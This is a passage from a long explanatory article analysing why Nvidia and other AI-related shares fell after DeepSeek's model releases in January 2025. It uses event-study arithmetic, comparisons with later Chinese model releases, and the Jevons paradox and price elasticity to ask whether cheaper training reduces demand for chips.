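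Beta (β) is how far the share typically moves when the market moves by 1%. Alpha (α) is its average return on a day when the market does not move, usually close to zero. Researchers estimate both using daily returns from before the event, so that the event does not affect the estimates. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of stock-index eligibility, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before its event. For an event that lasts several days, researchers add up the daily abnormal returns to get a cumulative abnormal return.

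For Nvidia, assume an alpha of zero and a beta of 2, so that the share normally moves twice as far as the market. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, which gives:

−17.0% − (0 + 2 × −1.5%) = −14.0%

The market's fall would then account for 3 of the 17 percentage points. The choice of beta makes little difference to the remaining fall, which is 14.8% with a beta of 1.5 and 13.3% with a beta of 2.5.

The choice of index matters more, because Nvidia is part of the S&P 500. The index weights companies by market value, and Nvidia made up roughly 7% of it, so Nvidia's 17% fall alone lowered the index by about 1.2%, most of the index's 1.5% fall. Using the S&P 500 as the benchmark therefore counts part of Nvidia's own fall as a market movement, which makes its abnormal return look too small.

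A version of the index that gives all 500 companies the same weight largely avoids this. It rose 0.1% on the day, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025). The table below keeps the beta of 2 and changes only the index. The dollar column multiplies each abnormal return by Nvidia's value before the fall, about $3.47 trillion.

| Market index | Index return | Expected Nvidia return | Abnormal return | In dollars |
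|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −3.0% | −14.0% | −$486 billion |
| S&P 500 without Nvidia (estimate) | −0.3% | −0.6% | −16.4% | −$569 billion |
| Equal-weighted S&P 500 | +0.1% | +0.2% | −17.2% | −$597 billion |

So practically all of Nvidia's loss was abnormal. Even the second row probably understates the abnormal part, because its index still includes Broadcom, Oracle and other companies hit by the same news.

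For companies whose shares barely moved, the choice of index can change the conclusion. If Amazon and Microsoft each have a beta of 1, Amazon had an abnormal gain of 1.7% against the S&P 500 and Microsoft an abnormal loss of only 0.6%. Against the equal-weighted index, Amazon gained 0.1% and Microsoft lost 2.2%. Amazon clearly avoided the sell-off, but only the comparison with the S&P 500 suggests that investors thought it would benefit from DeepSeek.

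### What the formal studies found

Several of the prices above come from a Bank of Italy paper by Taboga, who compares raw price changes, not abnormal returns, from the close on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. Taboga warns that companies were reporting their earnings at the time, and that the changes are not estimates of DeepSeek's effect. The paper's main contribution is a comparison with July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. The S&P 500 again fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.1%, but Nvidia lost only 4.6%. Rival Chinese developers fell the most, with Zhipu AI down 35.1% and MiniMax down 17.1%. Moonshot AI did not claim that Kimi K3 was unusually cheap to train, and the model's prices were close to those of leading American models.

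*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Yue Zhao, 2025), a preliminary paper from Singapore Management University, is a fuller event study. It covers the six trading days from 21 to 28 January and adjusts returns for three factors: the whole market's return, the gap in returns between small and large companies, and the gap between value shares, which are cheap relative to the company's assets, and growth shares, which are expensive.

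One part of the study covers 217 suppliers of AI and hardware, consisting of seven large technology companies (including Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple) and all the American computer and electronics firms in the data. Their average cumulative abnormal return was −4.6%. A quarter of them lost more than 7.7%, while another quarter lost less than 0.4% or gained. Firms that had talked about generative AI on investor calls in 2023 and 2024 did worse than the rest.

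The −4.6% probably understates DeepSeek's effect on AI suppliers. The six days include the rally after the Stargate announcement and the first day of Nvidia's recovery, and the average gives a small maker of electronic components the same weight as Nvidia. The adjustment also removes some of DeepSeek's effect, because it subtracts the usual effect of the gap between growth and value shares, and AI companies were a big part of that gap on 27 January. Hansen and Alpert reported that large growth shares fell 3.1% that day while large value shares rose 1.7%.

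Zhao mainly asked whether companies that might use AI had gained. Of 3,474 other American firms, 733 had mentioned generative AI on their calls, and their shares did 1.2 percentage points better than those of similar firms in the same industry that had not. Zhao values this difference at about $200 billion in total, a third of Nvidia's loss. The proposed reason is that a free model that companies can run on their own computers makes AI cheaper and keeps their data private.

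Almost all of this gain came from business and personal services, a group that includes most software companies. Zhao found that firms in this group that had mentioned AI did about 3.8 points better than those that had not. In all other industries, including banking and retail, the difference was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

The statistical test also treats the 3,474 firms as independent observations, although their returns all cover the same six days. If software shares rose that week for an unrelated reason, hundreds of firms would have gained together. Comparing firms within an industry does not fully solve this, because "business services" also includes staffing and advertising agencies. Zhao found no such gain in the six days before the release, which supports the result. But the same firms gained another 2.2 points over the following four weeks. Zhao takes this as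 a sign that investors had not overreacted, though it could equally mean that something else was lifting these shares.

Zhao repeated the analysis for Chinese companies and found a stronger effect. This is plausible because ChatGPT was not available in China, so DeepSeek gave companies there something they had lacked.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, studied share prices around 29 releases of leading AI models. Over five days, companies whose shares usually rise when AI use grows faster outperformed the least exposed companies by 1.7%. The paper lists 27 January 2025 as the day the market recognised R1, separately from the model's release a week earlier. The 1.7% is an average over many releases, not an estimate for that day.

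Nobody seems to have published a formal event study of the energy companies, but the wider market's decline explains little of the largest falls. Even if Vistra's beta were 3, the S&P 500's decline would account for only 4.5 of the 28.3 percentage points its shares lost.

### The rebound and the record

Nvidia's shares began to recover on 28 January. Daily Sabah's *Global selloff sheds $600B off Nvidia's value as DeepSeek jolts AI sector* reported that they rose nearly 6% in Frankfurt while technology shares in Europe were still falling. In New York, Nvidia's shares fluctuated before closing at about $129, up nearly 9%, recovering a little over two-fifths of Monday's loss.

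Nvidia's shares took months to recover the rest of their loss. They fell below $100 in April 2025, when President Trump's tariff announcements pushed down the whole market, and returned to their pre-DeepSeek price of $142.62 in June, about 20% above their close on 27 January.

Nvidia's shares fell 9.26% on 5 November 2026, their sharpest one-day decline since January 2025, according to Sen's *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock* (2026). The company lost $447 billion in market value, according to *英伟达收跌9.3%，市值单日蒸发4470亿美元* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻). The percentage fall was only a little over half that of January 2025, but the dollar loss was three-quarters as large because Nvidia was worth much more by then.

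Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, calculated that Nvidia fell 18.3%, or about $913 billion, over five trading days in the newer slide, compared with 15.9% in the worst five days around the DeepSeek shock. The newer slide also had different causes. Nvidia's directors had opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence operation had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and another report described how billions of dollars' worth of its hardware had reached China. AMD rose over those five days and Broadcom ended about level, whereas both had fallen with Nvidia in January 2025. After this slide, Nvidia still closed at $168.89 on 10 November, 18% above its price before the DeepSeek shock. By 28 November it had lost 26% for the month, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026).

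The $589 billion loss remains Nvidia's largest in a single day, and is probably the largest for any company. The closest known loss is Alphabet's in late October 2026, when its shares opened more than 13% lower, erasing about $500 billion, according to a headline in 每日经济新闻. Alphabet's shares would have had to close more than 15% lower to break the record.

### Did High-Flyer bet against Nvidia?

DeepSeek's owner is a hedge fund, so people soon asked whether it had profited from the crash. A fund can profit from falling shares by short selling, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back at a lower price. It can also buy put options, which give it the right to sell shares at a fixed price and so gain value when the shares fall. On X, the American hedge-fund manager Bill Ackman wondered whether DeepSeek's affiliate had made a fortune from put options on Nvidia and power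 companies.

No evidence seems to have become public that High-Flyer shorted the shares before they fell. The suspicion arises because the fund traded shares for a living and knew about DeepSeek's models before other investors. The lack of evidence doesn't rule this out, because US rules do not require funds to publish their individual short positions.

The timing would have made a bet against AI shares risky. DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month before the crash and released R1 a week before, and Nvidia's shares did not collapse either time. Anyone who made the bet when R1 came out would have had to hold it through the Stargate rally, and short-dated options might have expired before the fall. High-Flyer knew what DeepSeek was going to publish but had no obvious way of knowing that investors would react on 27 January.

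## Was it the published figure that moved prices?

Nvidia's shares closed at a record $149.43 on 6 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek published V3's training cost and three weeks before the crash. Share prices normally reflect important public news within hours, so a figure that had been public for a month seems an unlikely cause of the crash.

Old news can move prices if few people noticed it the first time. In May 1998, shares in EntreMed, a small biotechnology company, more than quadrupled in a day after The New York Times ran a front-page story about cancer drugs it held rights to. The journal Nature had published the underlying result more than five months earlier. Something similar probably happened with DeepSeek. The cost figure gave investors a reason to sell chip and power shares, but they acted on it only after R1 and the chatbot had made DeepSeek famous.

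### From the cost table to the crash

| Date | Event | Nvidia's closing price |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 and publishes its training cost | $139.93 |
| 6 January 2025 | Nvidia reaches its record close | $149.43 |
| 20 January | DeepSeek releases R1 | Market closed ($137.71 on 17 January) |
| 21 January | President Trump announces the Stargate data-centre project | $140.83 |
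| 22 January | A Bloomberg journalist asks whether DeepSeek changes what AI companies are worth | $147.07 |
| 24 January | A blogger publishes a long case against Nvidia's shares | $142.62 |
| 25 and 26 January | The blog post and predictions of a crash spread on social media | Market closed |
| 27 January | DeepSeek's app is ahead of ChatGPT in Apple's US store | $118.42 |

Specialists noticed the cost straight away. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, recalls that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it a "joke of a budget". Investors didn't react, either because they missed this or because they didn't think it mattered.

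R1 also got a slow start. *DeepSeek Flew Under the Radar*, a Surface Area newsletter post written the day after the crash, lists a handful of mostly technical outlets that covered the release and describes Nvidia's shares as flat all week. That is roughly right. The shares rose 4% on 22 January after the Stargate news and lost 3% on Friday 24 January, which may have been an early sign of the crash. Over the whole week they gained almost 4%.

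The argument that later drove down Nvidia's share price was already circulating on 22 January. That day Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcaster followed by many people in finance, asked on X whether, if DeepSeek was as good as it claimed and had spent a fraction of what its competitors did, anyone was changing how they valued AI companies or their suppliers. According to Surface Area, Bloomberg then went five days without another headline about DeepSeek. Ignorance can't fully explain the delay, because some professional investors must have seen the argument and decided either that it was wrong or that nobody else would act on it.

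On the Friday before Nvidia's shares fell, Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger in Brooklyn, published a 12,000-word case for betting against the company. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarises a MarketWatch article, reports that Emanuel saw 35 people reading it the next day. Then two technology investors, Chamath Palihapitiya and Naval Ravikant, shared it with their 1.8 million and 2.6 million followers, respectively.

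DeepSeek was only one of the threats to Nvidia that Emanuel described, so his case against the shares rested on much more than one training cost. According to the summary in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* (Willison, 2025), Emanuel traced the company's strength to its good Linux drivers, its CUDA software (the industry's standard way to program these chips), its fast links between chips, and profits large enough to pay for further research. The claim that his essay helped to start the crash rests on its timing, and DeepSeek's app was climbing the download charts on the same weekend.

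By Sunday, many people on social media expected Nvidia to crash the next morning. That expectation was itself a reason to sell, even for a trader who thought DeepSeek's costs were irrelevant.

### When attention peaked

*Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky* (Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez, 2026) measured how interest in DeepSeek grew among users in 17 Bluesky communities. Six of the communities were defined by their interest in AI or opposition to it, and 11 by academic discipline. A user counted as engaged for 24 hours after any post that mentioned DeepSeek.

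After R1's release, engagement rose slightly among AI researchers, people with a general interest in AI, computer scientists and engineers. Engagement among groups further from the subject stayed largely flat until 27 January. Of the eleven groups with enough data for a reliable estimate, ten peaked on the morning or early afternoon of 28 January (1.3 to 1.6 days after the start of the 27th).

Attention therefore peaked after the crash, though by less than it seems. Each count covers the previous 24 hours, so the busiest 24 hours of posting began between about 7 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. on the 27th. If the times are in UTC, as Bluesky's usually are, New York began trading at 2.30 p.m.

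People also seem to have heard the news from sources other than those they followed. On 27 January, economists who followed nobody already discussing DeepSeek began posting about it at 342 times the usual rate.

This evidence can't show whether the attention caused the crash or resulted from it. Huynh and colleagues chose 27 January as their starting point because of the app's ranking, the market fall and the press coverage, and their search for "deepseek" would also catch posts about Nvidia's losses. Bluesky's users are also not a sample of investors. But it is clear enough that specialists were talking about DeepSeek in the week of R1's release and that almost everyone else joined them on the 27th.

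### What each explanation predicts

The cost figure has at least six rivals as an explanation. They make different predictions about when shares should have fallen and which ones.

| Possible cause | When investors could know | Shares that should fall most |
|---|---|---|
| V3's training cost | 26 December | Chips, data-centre equipment and power, while buyers of computing gain |
| R1's quality | 20 January, or a few days later once people had tried it | AI developers and companies with large stakes in them |
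| R1's price to users | 20 January | Sellers of AI models, and chips if the price reflects low computing needs |
| Open weights | 26 December for V3, 20 January for R1 | Companies that sell access to closed models |
| The app's popularity | The weekend before the crash | Owners of rival chatbots |
| Chinese origin | 26 December | American technology companies in general |
| High valuations | Months before | Whatever had risen most |

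No single explanation in the table fits both the date and the pattern of losses. The app's popularity fits the date, but it doesn't explain why investors sold Siemens Energy or a Texas power producer. The training cost fits the losses best, because suppliers of computing fell while Meta and Amazon rose slightly, but it was published a month earlier. High valuations help explain why the falls were so large, since Nvidia had added nearly $3 trillion in value over three years, as McKenna noted, but they don't explain why the falls came on that Monday.

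A better explanation is that the cost figure, or something like it, determined which shares investors sold, while the app determined when they sold them. Good describes the sell-off as a delayed response to V3, which came once R1 and the app had made investors aware of V3's efficiency. Deutsche Bank likewise told clients in a note at the time that the app's growing popularity had drawn attention to how DeepSeek made its model. The app may also have made the cost claim more believable, because anyone could try it for free and see that a company with a supposedly tiny budget had built something good.

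R1's price is the strongest alternative explanation to the training cost, because it could have led investors to sell the same shares. DeepSeek charged outside developers $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its reasoning model o1-preview, 27 times as much. Taboga points out that the open weights also limited what anyone could charge for R1, since any company could rent chips and run the model itself. An investor who distrusted DeepSeek's accounts could therefore still conclude that R1 was cheap to run and that fewer chips might be needed. Nobody has found a way to separate the effect of R1's price from that of the training cost, because both were public and gave investors a reason to sell.

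Press reports did not clearly separate the V3 training cost from other news about DeepSeek either. Reuters' *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* (2025) blamed worries about a low-cost Chinese model, and reported DeepSeek's claim that its assistant used less data at a fraction of the cost of existing services, which is vaguer than the V3 figure. A subheading in RCR Wireless' *Dubious DeepSeek debut dings AI infrastructure drive* applied the $6 million figure to R1, although the article took the number from the December report. Deutsche Bank printed the training cost as "less than USD6bn", a thousand times too high. Many people took away only that the model was cheap, and the exact number mattered little.

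Hansen and Alpert named another trigger, DeepSeek's claim that R1 could perform advanced tasks without the most advanced chips. This is a version of the Chinese-origin explanation, since American export rules led DeepSeek to use weaker chips. The claim would explain Nvidia's fall but not the power companies', because weaker chips need electricity too.

The release of open weights might have moved prices on its own. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, compared 23 releases of open models with 24 of closed ones. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other large American technology companies did worse around the open releases than around the closed ones. But the estimates are too imprecise to settle the question, and the difference for the S&P 500 shrinks to roughly zero when releases from 2025 are included. The bond market results were clearer, with long-term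 US government yields rising around open releases and falling around closed ones. Open models from Chinese developers had much the same effect on yields as other open models, which is weak evidence that investors were not reacting to Chinese origin alone.

The study also shows why it is hard to settle this question with statistics. It measures market movements up to 15 trading days after each release. The crash came 5 trading days after R1 and 19 after V3, so the study counts it towards R1's effect and not V3's, regardless of what investors were reacting to.

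### DeepSeek's later cost disclosures

If low cost figures move prices by themselves, DeepSeek's later figures should have moved them too. On 1 March 2025, a Saturday, the company published what it cost to run V3 and R1 for users. Over one day it used an average of 1,814 H800 chips, which cost $87,072 at $2 per chip per hour. If it had charged R1's full price for every token processed or generated, its revenue would have been $562,027, a profit of 545% on the cost of the chips. DeepSeek called this theoretical because much of the use was free or charged at lower prices.

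This was arguably a stronger reason to worry about demand for chips than the V3 figure, because it suggested that DeepSeek's very low prices covered its computing costs several times over. Nvidia's shares fell by almost 9% on the following Monday. But on the same day President Trump confirmed tariffs on Canada and Mexico, the S&P 500 fell 1.8%, and reports that Nvidia's chips were reaching China despite the export controls raised the prospect of tighter controls. Assuming the beta of 2 used earlier for Nvidia, the market's fall accounts for about 3.5 of the 9 percentage points. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the rest.

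The $294,000 figure for R1's additional training came out on 17 September 2025 and led to another round of headlines about cheap Chinese AI. Nvidia's shares fell by less than 3% that day, after a report that China's internet regulator had told companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips. The shares rose by more than 3% the next day, when Nvidia announced an investment in Intel.

There was no second crash in September, but this is a weak test of whether V3's published figure moved prices. R1 was already eight months old, and the new figure added so little to V3's that it should not have moved prices much, even if V3's did.

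### V4: low prices and no cost figure

DeepSeek released V4, its next major model, on 24 April 2026. Like R1, it had open weights, performed close to the best American models, and cost much less to use. The larger version, V4-Pro, cost $3.48 per million output tokens. OpenAI charged $30 and Anthropic $25, according to Gordon.

This time DeepSeek gave no training cost. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report, lists parameters, tokens, learning rates and batch sizes, but neither GPU hours nor a dollar figure. It does contain enough for a rough estimate. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, so by the rule of six its pre-training took:

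6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about three times as much as V3. If the chips worked at the same speed as V3's, it would take about 7.9 million GPU hours, or $16 million at $2 an hour. The smaller V4-Flash, with 13 billion parameters per token and 32 trillion tokens, would take about 2 million GPU hours, or $4 million.

These estimates leave out more than the same calculation did for V3. Post-training took a tiny part of V3's training hours, but for V4, DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models, for subjects such as mathematics and coding, and then trained the final model to imitate them. The report doesn't include enough information to work out what that cost. The training speed is also a guess, because V4 has a different design and may have run on different chips.

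Weijin (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that Nvidia's shares rose by more than 4% on the day of V4's release. In Hong Kong, shares in two rival Chinese developers, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas (the listed name of Zhipu AI), each fell by more than 9%. Shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's AI chips, rose by 10%. Gordon links this gain to DeepSeek's use of Huawei's chips for V4.

If a low price, open weights and Chinese origin had been enough to cause Nvidia's fall in 2025, V4 should at least have hurt the stock. That it didn't fits the view that the fall also depended on the training cost. But V4 was also less of a surprise. People had been waiting for it for months, DeepSeek itself estimated that the model was three to six months behind the best American ones, and its price advantage was 7 to 9 times instead of 27. A 4% rise in one stock on one day could also have had another cause, a possibility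 Weijin does not discuss.

### Taboga's comparison with Kimi K3

The comparison that Taboga makes between R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is a fuller test.

The two models had a similar standing when they came out, but their prices differed greatly. R1 was roughly level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science. K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests. K3 cost $15 per million tokens of output, half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running the whole set of tests cost only 29% less with K3 ($2,437) than with GPT-5.6 Sol ($3,443). Running them with either of two weaker models, Grok 4.5 and GLM-5.2, cost less than a third as much as with K3. K3 was also the slowest of the six models compared.

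| | R1: 24 to 27 January 2025 | K3: 15 to 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| World shares | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
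| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | None traded | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | None traded | −1.8% |
| Zhipu AI | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

Taboga reads R1 as news about how much computing AI needs, which would hurt companies that sell chips. K3, in Taboga's reading, was news that one more company could supply a leading model at the going price, which would hurt companies that sell models. Until K3 came out, Zhipu had the best open model and MiniMax had the only one that accepted images and video directly, so both lost a selling point. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish open models, but their shares fell little or rose. Taboga attributes this to the large businesses around their models, with customers, cloud services and devices that a rival's release does not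 take away.

The share prices of Meta and Amazon support this reading. Both companies buy a lot of computing. Their shares held up in January 2025 but fell in July 2026, when the companies faced another competitor without the prospect of savings on computing.

The Chinese developers' huge losses are much weaker evidence than they seem. Zhipu and MiniMax listed only in January 2026, so nobody can know how their shares would have reacted to R1. By April those shares had also risen about 700% and 370% from their offer prices, according to Gordon. Investors selling whatever had risen most would have produced the same losses.

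Taboga's warning that these raw price changes do not measure a model's effect also applies to K3. July 2026 was an earnings season, chip shares were already being revalued, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Such events could have added to the falls or partly offset them, so the falls don't even give an upper limit for the effect of a release. The exact dates are also partly a matter of judgement, and the R1 column covers one day of trading while the K3 column covers two. The OpenAI and Anthropic prices come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can make prices unreliable.

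Chip shares complicate the view that the cost figure was essential. They fell 6.7% worldwide around K3's release, more than half of what they lost in January 2025, even though K3 came with no claim of cheap training. Either the revaluation already under way explains most of that fall, or investors will sell chip shares on news of a strong Chinese model whatever it cost to train. Taboga's data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

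### Had investors learned from 2025?

Another explanation for why V4 and K3 did so much less damage to Nvidia's share price is that investors had already been through the DeepSeek crash. Nvidia's shares had recovered within five months and its sales had kept growing, so anyone who sold in the panic and stayed out had lost money. By 2026, a second cheap Chinese model would have frightened investors less even if it had come with a cost table like V3's.

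Some analysts described such a change of mood before V4 came out. In a CNBC report carried by Vietnam Star, Arun Chandrasekaran of the research firm Gartner said there was less fear of a sudden "commoditization shock" that would make AI models interchangeable and cheap. He attributed the change to the steady stream of new models from competing American companies.

The speed of the reactions fits this too. The market took a week to react to R1 but reacted to K3 almost immediately. Investors had apparently learned to watch Chinese releases, and perhaps also to consider which companies each release threatened.

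Both explanations predict what happened to Nvidia in 2026, so the reactions to V4 and K3 cannot show that the missing cost figure made the difference. The first month after V3's release is more informative, because investors had no earlier DeepSeek crash to learn from. The figure was public, the model was good and its weights were open, and Nvidia's shares went on to reach a record. It is much harder to say whether the shares would still have lost 17% in January if DeepSeek had released R1 and the app without ever publishing a training cost. R1's price alone would probably have worried some of the same investors.

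## Does cheaper training mean fewer chips?

Investors who sold chip and power shares, whether alarmed by V3's training cost or R1's price, were predicting that companies would buy less computing if AI needed less of it. Brian Jacobsen, chief economist at Annex Wealth Management, told Reuters on the day of the crash that DeepSeek "could mean less demand for chips", as well as fewer power stations and large data centres.

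Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. DeepSeek trained a model close to the best ones with about a tenth of the computing.
2. Other developers can do the same.
3. Developers and their customers want about as much AI as they had already planned for.
4. So the planned purchases of chips are too high.

The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B supports the first premise, at least among open models, and DeepSeek's published methods make the second plausible. But nothing DeepSeek published supports the third. If people want much more AI once it is cheaper, the conclusion doesn't follow.

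Some banks took the argument seriously. J.P. Morgan's *Top Market Takeaways* (2025) modeled a pessimistic scenario in which the big cloud companies cut capital expenditure by nearly 24%, returning it to its 2015–2019 share of revenue. According to Wccftech (2025), analysts at Raymond James thought DeepSeek's progress was bad news for large GPU clusters, and Sandeep Deshpande of JPMorgan suggested that the AI investment cycle might be overhyped.

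### The Jevons paradox and other replies

The best-known reply is the Jevons paradox, named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons. In 1865 he observed that England's coal consumption had risen enormously because James Watt's steam engine, which needed less coal than earlier engines, had come into such wide use. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied this to AI on the day of the crash, writing "Jevons paradox strikes again!" on LinkedIn (Rogelberg, 2025, *Satya Nadella believes Chinese AI startup DeepSeek could be a win*). He predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient. The investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald made the same argument and recommended buying Nvidia's shares if they weakened. Bank of America's analysts, quoted by Fortune (2025), expected cheaper models to speed up adoption by businesses.

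In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*, Nvidia praised DeepSeek's work and said that inference, or running a trained model for its users, needs large numbers of GPUs. It also pointed to "test-time scaling", the finding that models such as R1 give better answers when they use more computation on each one.

Amodei objected to the assumption that developers want a model of fixed quality. In his example, a $10 million model might solve 40% of important coding tasks and a $100 million model 60%. Doubling efficiency would let a developer reach 40% for $5 million or 60% for $50 million. He argued that developers put the whole saving into smarter models, and usually raise their budgets too, because better models are so valuable. He called the 17% fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling".

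In a note reposted by the blog climateerinvest (2025), Bernstein's analysts wrote that even if DeepSeek had cut costs tenfold, the cost of leading models was already rising by about that much every year. A tenfold saving would therefore offset roughly one year's growth. The analysts added that such growth could not go on forever.

Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing, so neither was neutral. But Digitopoly's *Artificial Intelligence and the Jevons Paradox* (2025) reads Nadella's post as a fairly modest warning not to assume that efficiency must reduce demand for GPUs. That is easier to defend than a claim that efficiency must increase demand.

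### When total spending rises

Both sides can be right, depending on how strongly buyers respond to price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the elasticity is the same at every price, and call it e. If the cost of a unit of AI capability falls by a factor of k, people use k^e times as much of it. Spending is price times quantity, so:

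new spending ÷ old spending = (1 ÷ k) × k^e = k^(e − 1)

For a tenfold fall in cost (k = 10), this gives:

| Elasticity (e) | AI capability used | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 0.10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 31.6 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

The first row shows the strictest version of the sellers' third premise, in which people want the same amount of AI whatever it costs. With an elasticity of 0.5, people use three times as much AI, but spending on it still falls by 68%. With an elasticity of 1.5, spending more than triples. Lower prices increase total spending only if the elasticity is above 1, and *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) states the same condition for demand curves whose elasticity varies with price.

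If the price of a GPU hour stays the same and sellers pass their savings on to customers, the number of GPU hours changes by the same factor as spending on computing, so the last column also applies to chips. The number of chips in use therefore rises only if the elasticity is above 1. AI use rises in every row except the first, so more use alone is not enough to prove Nadella right.

Jevons observed that coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient, but many other resources don't follow this pattern. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, written in early 2025, points out that most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total energy use. Better fuel economy in cars mostly saves fuel, while more efficient use of water has often increased consumption.

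The cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from a negligible share of GDP in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell as a share of GDP after the dot-com crash, although computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggested that the market had become saturated. It expected spending on AI computing to keep growing as long as AI could take over new kinds of work, but to fall if progress stalled at chatbots that everyone already had.

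### What the V3 figure can and cannot tell investors

V3's training cost is evidence about k, the saving in computing, but not about e, the elasticity, which depends on what businesses, users and developers would do with cheaper AI. A law firm's plans for AI at a tenth of the price would have been the same whether DeepSeek had reported one million GPU hours or ten million.

The figure must be interpreted carefully even as evidence about k, because companies that ordered chips in 2024 already expected models to become more efficient. Only the unexpected part of the saving should have changed their plans. If they had expected a fivefold saving and got a tenfold one, k would be 2. At an elasticity of 0.5, spending would then be 29% below plan instead of 68%. If V3 was exactly on trend, as Amodei argued, k would be 1 and the plans would need no change, whatever the elasticity.

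The V3 figure also covers only training, while much of the demand for chips comes from serving, or answering users' requests. A developer pays for a training run once, however many customers the model has, but serving costs grow with every token. The effect on chip demand therefore depends on how much the cost of each falls, and how much training and serving each increase in response.

For training, the buyers are a small number of developers. The elasticity is 1 if they keep their budgets fixed and train better models, as in Amodei's account, and higher if better results persuade them to raise their budgets. Epoch AI thought V3's methods were particularly likely to raise budgets, because its new attention mechanism and its way of organising the experts should also improve much larger models. Very large training runs would then be a better investment.

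For serving, the buyers are the businesses and individuals who use the models, and cheaper training helps them only if it makes tokens cheaper. V3's mixture of experts reduced both costs because it requires less computation in both training and use, but the link between the two costs is generally looser. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices, estimates an elasticity of 0.43 between a model's training cost and its price. On that estimate, a model that costs a tenth as much to train sells its tokens for 37% of the price. This is a correlation across models, probably partly because small models are cheap both to train and to run.

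Serving models to users could keep chip demand very high even if training cost nothing. Processing a token for a user takes only the forward pass, about two FLOP per active parameter, compared with six in training. V3 would therefore need to serve about 44 trillion tokens to use as much arithmetic as its pre-training did. In one week of July 2026, customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, used 58 trillion. Processing all of them with V3 would have taken more arithmetic than its entire pre-training. The comparison is rough because it leaves out attention and because providers can save work by storing prompts that customers send repeatedly.

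R1 also made the effect on serving harder to predict, because each token was cheap but its long reasoning used more tokens per answer. A user who switched from an ordinary chatbot to R1 could easily have needed more computing than before.

### Attempts to measure the elasticity

Researchers have since tried to estimate how demand for AI responds to price, mostly with OpenRouter's data. *State of AI* (2026) compares models using data on 100 trillion tokens and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. At face value, this implies an elasticity of about 0.06, so a tenfold price cut would reduce spending by almost 90%.

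Expensive models are usually better, and their quality attracts users whom the price would otherwise put off. Comparing models can therefore make buyers look far less sensitive to price than they are. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) notes that researchers need to observe price changes for the same model to avoid this error.

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated price elasticities of demand just above 1. They used day-to-day changes in the prices that different companies charge for serving the same open model. At an elasticity of 1.1, for example, a tenfold price cut would raise spending by 26%.

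The elasticity of the whole market is probably lower. When one provider cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other providers of the same model, which raises its sales but not total use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a short-run Jevons paradox is unlikely, though they could not fully rule out that demand also influenced prices. The long-run response might be much larger, because companies need time to build products around cheap AI, but nobody seems to have a good estimate of it.

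Another of their findings fits Amodei's argument better. The best models of 2023 became about 1,000 times cheaper, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant. Customers evidently used much of the saving to move to better models.

### What companies bought after the crash

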